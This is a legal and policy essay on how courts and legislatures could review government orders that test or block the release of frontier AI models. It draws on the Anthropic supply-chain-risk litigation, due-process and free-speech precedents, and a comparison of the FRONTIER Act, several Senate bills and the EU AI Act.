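The last of these was an expedited case, and it still took 200 days from filing to ruling. Anthropic filed it on March 9, asked for an emergency suspension two days later, was refused on April 8, argued the case on May 19 and lost on September 25, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A frontier model that stays competitive for six months would have been out of date before the court ruled on it.

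For a developer, then, the early ruling on whether to suspend the decision is often the one that matters most. It can come quickly. Anthropic sued in California and won a preliminary injunction from Judge Lin 17 days later, on March 26. But a judge deciding that fast has to rely heavily on the documents the government has already produced, which is another reason to require a proper record from the start.

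### Evidence that the company can't see

The government may be unwilling to show a developer the evidence against its model. This is reasonable if the evidence is a log of attacks on industrial controllers. Traditionally, the judge inspects the secret material without the company or its lawyers present. This keeps the material secret, but nobody in the room has both the knowledge and the motive to point out the government's mistakes.

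In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit set a minimum for the process the government owed a company whose purchase it had blocked. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought wind-farm projects in Oregon close to a Navy training site. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign purchases, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The law barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the judges held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure, because the Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process. Ralls was entitled to notice of the action, the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence, but not to anything classified.

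Ralls matters for AI because export law also bars most ordinary review while leaving constitutional claims open. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit (2026) ruled on a similar complaint from Hesai, a Chinese lidar maker that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The court concluded that the Pentagon had to disclose the unclassified basis for a proposed listing, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). A lower court had thought any failure to consult Hesai was harmless, but the appeals court would not assume that a reply from Hesai would have made no difference. It still left the listing in place.

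These rights give little protection if the government classifies everything. The TikTok case nearly tested this. In April 2024 Congress gave the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until January 19, 2025 to sell it or have it barred from American app stores. The government defended the law partly with classified filings that TikTok's lawyers could not read. TikTok objected and proposed that the court at least appoint a special master, a neutral official, to examine them.

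The D.C. Circuit in December 2024 and the Supreme Court the following month both upheld the TikTok law on the public record alone, so neither had to settle the question of secret evidence. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence of China forcing TikTok to manipulate what Americans saw, but the judges accepted its prediction of what China might do. Justice Gorsuch wrote that he was glad the Court had not considered the secret evidence, saying its use raised obvious constitutional concerns.

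An AI regulator should publish reasons that justify its decision without relying on secret evidence. It could publish the model's score and a general description of the simulated network without revealing any of the attacks. The developer could then argue that the network was unrealistic or that its released version has safeguards the tested one lacked. If the regulator can't publish even that much without revealing a secret, developers probably had no way to design to its standard.

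### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The most relevant American rulings so far come from a dispute about buying AI, not releasing it. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without them. Judge Lin later remarked that one threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security.

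Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth published his ban on contractors. The formal designation followed on March 3, under two statutes. Because Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts at once, and it won in one and lost in the other.

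| Question | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Did Anthropic fit? | No, since it had openly refused a contract term | Yes, since it trains Claude to refuse some tasks |
| Did the Pentagon consider milder measures? | No, it only asserted that none would work | Yes, it could reasonably prefer a clean break |
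| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes | No, a chance to reply afterwards was enough |
| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes | No, the cause was the contract dispute |
| Result | Designation set aside, with a permanent injunction | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

In the California case, the government's record was thin, consisting mainly of a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Pentagon regulations called for a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. Michael warned in the memo that Anthropic could switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. But Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before use. The government dropped this argument and argued instead that an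 update could be "poisoned". Two days after finding that Anthropic was hostile, Michael had emailed the company that they were "very close" to a deal. Judge Lin concluded that the government's stated reason was a pretext.

Her ruling also shows why a company needs to see the evidence. She found that the memo rested on a basic misunderstanding of how the technology works, which Anthropic could easily have corrected if anyone had asked. The government could not use secrecy as an excuse, because it had filed the whole record in public. If the memo had been classified and a judge had read it alone, the mistake might well have gone uncorrected.

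In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. Claude's restrictions had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a current overseas operation. The majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions about motive, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but thought motive irrelevant under the broader statute. That statute also lets an official delay notice to the supplier if national security is urgently at stake.

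Judge Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced a restriction it disliked. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the everyday example of a software supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying. Such a supplier could "deny" the government its service, and so might count as a risk.

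The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on procedure. Judge Lin found no emergency, since the Pentagon kept using Claude and controlled when any new version would be installed. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon needed to act fast. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic says the majority excused the missing steps because they would not have changed Hegseth's mind, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. If so, the ruling is hard to reconcile with what the same court told Hesai five weeks earlier. An official who has publicly made up his mind should not be able to cite that as proof that listening would have been pointless.

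For now both rulings stand. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in department work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The California injunction remained in force with no further action, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases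 since 2018.

Someone drafting an AI testing law can learn a good deal from the two cases, although neither court was reviewing a safety test and a government has more freedom to choose its suppliers than to forbid a sale to the public. A few words in the definition determined whether Anthropic's conduct was covered, and an urgency clause helped determine whether the government had to hear from the company first.

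### Whether an AI model is speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts are most hostile to prior restraints, which block speech before anyone has heard it. If a model is speech, a rule against releasing models without a licence looks like a prior restraint.

Mark and Scher think the algorithms used to train and run a model are probably protected, since engineers write them in readable code and discuss them with each other. They rely partly on a 1990s case in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the export licence he needed to publish an encryption program. A district court treated his source code as speech. On appeal, a Ninth Circuit panel also sided with him but did not extend the protection to object code, the version only a machine reads. The court later withdrew the panel's opinion, so it is not binding. Mark and Scher compare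 a model's weights to object code, since nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one, and conclude that the weights are probably not protected.

A model's output is harder to classify. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect it as the speech of the person using the model, just as they would protect a pamphlet regardless of which press printed it. Readers also have rights. The Supreme Court has upheld Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, even though its authors could not claim such a right themselves. By contrast, the law professor Peter Salib argues that a model's output is nobody's protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's death, said she was not prepared at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

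If courts do treat a model as speech, a licensing scheme would have to satisfy *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman had shown a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, who agreed that they would have passed it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the scheme lacked three safeguards:

1. The censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove there that the law does not protect it.
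2. Until a court rules, the censor can hold a film only for a short, fixed period.
3. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland had left it to the exhibitor to appeal and set no time limit. In the one earlier case on record, the first court ruling took four months and the final one six. Anthropic's expedited case in Washington took slightly longer than that.

Many lawyers would object that none of this applies to a test for hacking ability. A regulator that tests whether a model can take over a network is judging what the model does, not any opinion it expresses, just as a building inspector may reject an expressive skyscraper because its fire exits are inadequate. In the TikTok case the Supreme Court assumed that the law affected speech but upheld it under a fairly lenient standard, because the law's aim was unrelated to the content of the videos. In 1990 three justices also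 dropped Freedman's first safeguard for licences to run adult businesses, because an applicant with a business at stake has every reason to go to court itself, and the same argument could apply to a company like OpenAI.

Critics reply that a language model's function is to produce language, so its useful parts can't be separated from its expressive ones. This is more convincing for some tests than others. A regulator that measured hacking ability could probably defend its test in court, but one that failed a model for its political answers, as China's can, would be acting as a censor. The Supreme Court held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that even a permit scheme that ignores content needs standards clear enough to guide officials and let courts review their decisions. A test with a secret passing threshold would have trouble meeting that requirement.

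A developer can also make a free-speech claim without showing that its model is speech. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which would have been unlawful whatever the company made. Published criteria would help honest officials answer such claims. A regulator that has refused an outspoken company's model can rebut a charge of retaliation much more easily if it can show that it held back a friendly company's model for the same score.

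### Three designs for review

A legislature could leave appeals to the ordinary courts, create a specialist panel with security-cleared lawyers, or make every government order temporary unless a court confirms it.

| Design | Speed | Who sees secret evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary courts | About 2 to 4 weeks for an interim ruling, 6 months or more for a final one | The judge | The product may be obsolete by the end |
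| Specialist panel | Perhaps 3 weeks, if everyone already has clearance | The panel and the cleared lawyers | Closed hearings and little outside scrutiny |
| Orders that lapse | A fixed limit, such as 14 days | Whoever the court allows | The government may have to argue before it is ready |

Ordinary courts are independent and publish their reasons, and the other designs would be weaker on both counts. But courts are slow and tend to defer to the government. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military technology in wartime, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. A developer would face the same comparison whenever the government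 cited national security, and would usually lose.

Members of a specialist panel could learn enough about AI testing to notice a badly configured test. Britain has a similar panel for deportations on security grounds, the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, which Parliament created in 1997. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues against the government, but generally can't talk to the person facing deportation after reading it. That restriction would be a serious handicap in AI cases, because the developer's engineers are the people most likely to spot a flaw in the test. The panel could reduce the problem by giving the advocate a technical expert and by passing the advocate's written questions to the developer once officials had checked them for secrets.

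Each lawyer or expert given security clearance would slightly widen the circle of people who know the secrets, but a panel that hears too much from one side is the greater danger. The American court that authorises intelligence surveillance heard almost entirely from the government for decades, until Congress provided for cleared outside lawyers in 2015.

Temporary orders would follow Freedman most closely, whether or not the First Amendment demands it. The regulator could block a release at once, but would have to file its evidence within, say, three days, and the order would end after 14 days unless a judge confirmed it. If a model had a commercial life of six months, a mistaken 14-day order would take up about 8% of it. The government would have to go to court, so a company too small or too nervous to sue would have the same protection as Anthropic. The Center for American Progress wants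 court review to apply whatever legal authority officials use. Without that rule, officials could avoid the 14-day limit by sending an export-control letter.

A dangerous model could be released because a judge was slow or the government's lawyers were unprepared. That risk seems tolerable unless the developer wants to publish the weights. In that case, the judge should be able to extend the order once, for perhaps another 30 days, if the government shows that the danger is real. A specialist panel could handle these confirmations, with appeals to the D.C. Circuit on points of law. Keeping the panel ready would cost money, though it might hear only two or three cases a year, and the government would have to trust a few more people with its secrets.

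## Comparing current bills and laws on AI testing

No federal law in the United States requires anyone to test a frontier model before release. Members of Congress have proposed several such laws, and the European Union has a law that lets officials examine the most capable models. Unlike the rules for new drugs, none of the published texts would require a model to pass a test before it is released.

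### Where each text stands

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed American proposal. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill is still in committee, but Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

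Two Senate bills are also in committee. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal sponsored the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). In September 2026 they pressed Senate leaders for a vote, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" in a letter obtained by Solender (2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Democrat Mark Warner introduced the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in July. He and two other Democrats later introduced another bill, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, but a Republican objection blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

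Two other American proposals have no published text. Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a draft with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays its terms from a Reuters report. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). In November Cruz still hoped for a deal on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a six-point framework in October (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

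Any bill that has not become law expires when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump, who can veto any bill, has called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to push for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing uncertain. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, so her outline may matter even though it lacks detail.

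The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is already law. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

| Question | FRONTIER Act | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Senate draft | Warner's July bill | Cantwell's framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In House committees | In Senate committee | Talks stalled, no public text | In Senate committee | Principles only | In force |
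| Who is covered? | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations | The most advanced models | Models very good at tasks that pose a serious risk | Frontier models, including open ones | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Who tests? | Developers, with private auditors and verifiers checking the larger ones | Energy Department | In dispute | National Security Agency (NSA) | Government and third parties | Developers and outside evaluators; the EU's AI Office can also test |
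| Which criteria are public? | The general standard and the minimum rules | Only who is covered; the testing is classified | Unknown | Only a broad definition of who is covered | Undecided | Legal duties and a code of practice |
| Who makes them? | Commerce Department, by notice and comment | Energy Department | Unknown | An expert board at NIST | NIST | EU lawmakers; the AI Office oversees the code |
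| Deadline and default rule | No wait before release | No deadline for tests; release barred unless the developer takes part | Unknown | NSA gets 21 days, then release is allowed | Undecided | No wait for approval |
| Who may block a release? | Commerce secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Nobody, if the developer takes part | The government | Nobody, if the NSA got its 21 days | Undecided | European Commission |
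| What review is available? | Commerce hearing, then a federal court | Nothing specific | Federal court | Nothing specific | Undecided | EU courts |

### Watching the developer or testing the model

Under Warner's bill and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, developers would have to submit their models to a government laboratory. The FRONTIER Act relies instead on continuous checks of the company, and nobody outside it has to examine a particular model before release. The checks increase with the company's size over the previous three years:

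- Any developer of a frontier model must publish a report on it by the day of release, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. An independent auditor checks every year whether it follows the plan.
- A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI, must also hire a licensed private verifier, which judges at least every six months whether the plan and the company's safeguards are good enough.

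A developer must have revenue as well as spending to fall into the second or third group, so a laboratory that spent billions but sold nothing would have only the lightest duties. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants audits for all frontier developers (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, defends the narrower coverage as a way to spare start-ups (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

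The verifier would apply a public standard that could allow the release of a model with a substantial risk of catastrophe. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage, in certain ways such as a cyberattack. The developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. If a model has a 5% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, the expected loss is $500 million, so on a literal reading the model would meet the standard if it were worth $1 billion to its users. Commerce would write the detailed rules by notice and comment, but it could not change this definition.

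Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, favours combining one public standard with competing test methods. Verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress, and Commerce could revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had approved proved unsafe. Some in the industry called the auditing in an earlier draft "aggressive" and objected to the data developers would have to share, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

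The threat of losing a licence would give verifiers a strong reason to be careful, but that penalty would mostly come after something had gone wrong. The developer would still choose its own verifier, as European carmakers chose their testers, though Commerce would have to write rules on conflicts of interest. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over disasters unless they committed wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier could lose its business but would not have to compensate the victims.

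### Thresholds that only go up

Commerce could raise the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, Commerce could not bring that model under the rules without a new law. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could propose a broader or narrower definition, but Congress would have to approve it. In Europe, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities justify it.

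Warner's bill avoids the problem by covering models according to what they can do. It also covers systems that combine several models. But a developer could not tell from the words "high levels of performance" whether its model qualified. A new board at NIST, with members from government, industry and outside both, would work out how to measure performance. The bill gives Commerce 90 days to set up the board but gives the board no deadline for finishing the measure. The bill does not delay the duty to submit models, so developers might at first have to guess whether theirs qualify.

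In August, Warner and four other Democrats criticised the Trump administration's "opaque standards" for judging models (Sen. Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). His own bill would be only slightly more transparent. The board would give public notice of its meetings, but it could close those that dealt with classified or commercial information, and nobody would have to publish the tests or the results.

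The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the public even less information. The Energy Department would run classified tests, give each developer a report, and send Congress recommendations for permanent rules, updated every year. The bill sets no pass mark, because its main purpose is to gather evidence for those rules. But a developer could release a model only while taking part in the testing programme and handing over whatever the department asked for, including the weights and training data. The penalty for breaking this rule would be at least $1 million a day. The bill does not define taking part, so slow testing might keep a model off the market even if the department never decided it was dangerous.

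### Who may stop a release

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, observes that the government would see a great deal but could act only on large events. For example, a verifier might find that a company's filters against hacking were weak but not believe that disaster was near. The company would have 14 days to describe its planned response. The bill sets no fine for planning to do very little, though Commerce's rules could make some fixes compulsory. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix such weaknesses early.

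Many Republicans would rather give the government less power. Roger Williams, a Republican congressman from Texas, warned against "too much government drama" in Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*. Anthropic has drafted a bill under which Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). That requirement would give developers the protection that Maryland's film exhibitors lacked in *Freedman*. It would also suit Anthropic, which lost two models in June because of a government letter.

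The Senate draft seems to go further than the FRONTIER Act. Stan reports that the government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and that developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power to give the government or who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz has spoken of "independent judges". Warner complained to Reuters that much of the draft dealt with reporting incidents after they happened.

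The FRONTIER Act would also stop the government from using other powers to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue to enforce this. This provision looks like a response to the export-control letter that took Fable offline. Officials could still send such a letter if they gave another reason, such as keeping a useful tool from a foreign army. A court would then have to decide whether that was the real reason.

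Another clause could discourage Commerce from publishing test methods. Before making a formal finding of imminent risk, the secretary must apply any relevant test methods that Commerce has published and include the results. But Commerce doesn't have to publish any methods, so a secretary could avoid this duty by publishing none.

The sponsors and their critics also disagree about state laws. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose, audit or report catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders to let states go beyond the federal minimum. They also wanted the government to set binding safety standards itself. A single national rule would be simpler for developers, but if it proved too weak, states could not make up for it in those areas.

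### How Europe's AI Office can examine a model

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American bills' threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Most of the detail is in the code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply. Signatories set their own limits on acceptable risk. Around the time they release a model, they send a report on it to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, but they don't have to wait for a response before releasing it.

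If the AI Office has doubts about a model, it can go further:

1. It asks the developer for documents and further information.
2. It can evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the EU's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult a board of national representatives.
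3. The Commission asks for access to the model, which can include the source code. It must state its reasons and set a deadline.
4. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. If the developer refuses access or ignores the request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

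The Act sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation, and the model can stay on sale in the meantime. Delays by the office therefore leave the public exposed to any risks the model poses, whereas under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill they might hold up the developer instead.

Officials must protect trade secrets, source code and security information. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. These rules are sensible, but the EU AI Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish its findings. The Commission publishes a list of the models with systemic risk, and signatories of the code publish summaries of their own reports only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk. The FRONTIER Act would give outsiders more information. A very large developer would have to publish each regular report from its verifier within 30 days and explain anything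 it blacked out, and the Commerce Department could review whether it had blacked out too much.

A developer normally has two months to ask the EU's courts to annul a Commission decision, and the courts can also cancel or change a fine. But the Act calls the Commission's instructions "requests", so the courts may have to settle whether a developer can immediately challenge a request to withdraw a model or must first refuse it and risk a fine.

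### One model under two bills

Suppose a very large American developer has a new model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The developer will run the model on its own computers and is ready to release it on day 0. Assume that either Warner's July bill or the FRONTIER Act is law and that the necessary offices and rules exist.

Under Warner's bill, on day 0 the developer gives the NSA the model's weights and the software to run them, and it registers the model with NIST before release. If the NSA's testers get the model to take over a simulated water plant on day 18, they might want three more weeks to find out whether the public version's safeguards would prevent this. The developer may still release the model on day 21. The NSA can send security guidance, but the developer doesn't have to follow it. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory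 access* notes that the bill has no rule for unfinished tests or procedure for disputed results.

Officials who wanted to stop the release would have to find another legal power, and might well send another export-control letter. They would know more about the model than they knew about Fable, but the legal doubts would be the same. The public would see the model's name in a register but learn nothing about the water plant.

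The developer might also believe that the bill didn't cover its model. The bill requires NIST to let companies contest the need to register, but it has no similar procedure for contesting the duty to give the NSA access. If the developer didn't give access, the Attorney General would give it seven days to withdraw the model and submit it. A judge might not consider whether the bill covered the model until the government sued for fines. Those start at $100,000 a day, or about $36.5 million a year, and some companies might prefer paying them to complying. The fines also apply to each day the model is on sale without the NSA's guidance, so a developer that had broken the rule and kept selling the model would be fined until the NSA wrote that guidance.

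Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer publishes its report and releases the model on day 0. The table shows what happens if the developer's verifier then finds the same problem.

| Day | Event | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer releases the model | Assumption |
| 10 | The verifier concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Assumption |
| 13 | Last day for the verifier to tell the commerce secretary | Bill: 72 hours |
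| 15 | The secretary issues a provisional order without warning, and the model goes offline | Assumption |
| 18 | Last day for the secretary to send Congress a copy | Bill: 3 days |
| 25 | The developer asks for a hearing on the last possible day | Bill: 10 days after the order |
| 55 | Last day for the secretary to decide after the hearing | Bill: 30 days after the request |
| 59 | The secretary issues a final order, and the developer sues | Assumption; the provisional order would end on day 60 |
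| 69 | Last day for the court to set a timetable | Bill: 10 days after the lawsuit |
| 149 | The final order ends unless the secretary renews it | Bill: 90 days |

The developer cannot take its case to court for 44 days, unless it claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. If a frontier model stays competitive for six months, 44 days is about a quarter of its commercial life. The developer could cut the wait to 37 days at most by asking for a hearing immediately. Fable was offline for 19 days, so under this bill its whole shutdown could have passed before a court could review whether the evidence justified it.

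The public might not hear about the order from Commerce during those weeks either. The secretary must publish final orders, and the reasons for lifting any order early, but not provisional orders. If a provisional order expired, Commerce would never have to publish anything about it, although Congress would have a copy.

At the hearing, the secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that it is adequate. This gives the developer a much stronger right than Anthropic had in June. But the evidence might include a classified attack from the NSA. The bill makes no exception for secrets and provides no security-cleared lawyer. The secretary could reveal the attack, defend the order without it, or withhold it and leave a court to decide whether the hearing was fair.

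If the developer had published the model's weights on day 0, an order on day 15 would be almost useless, because it would bind only the developer and anyone knowingly working with it. The secretary could block the release beforehand, but would have to learn of the danger in time. Warner's bill would give the NSA 21 days to discover the danger but no power to prevent the release.
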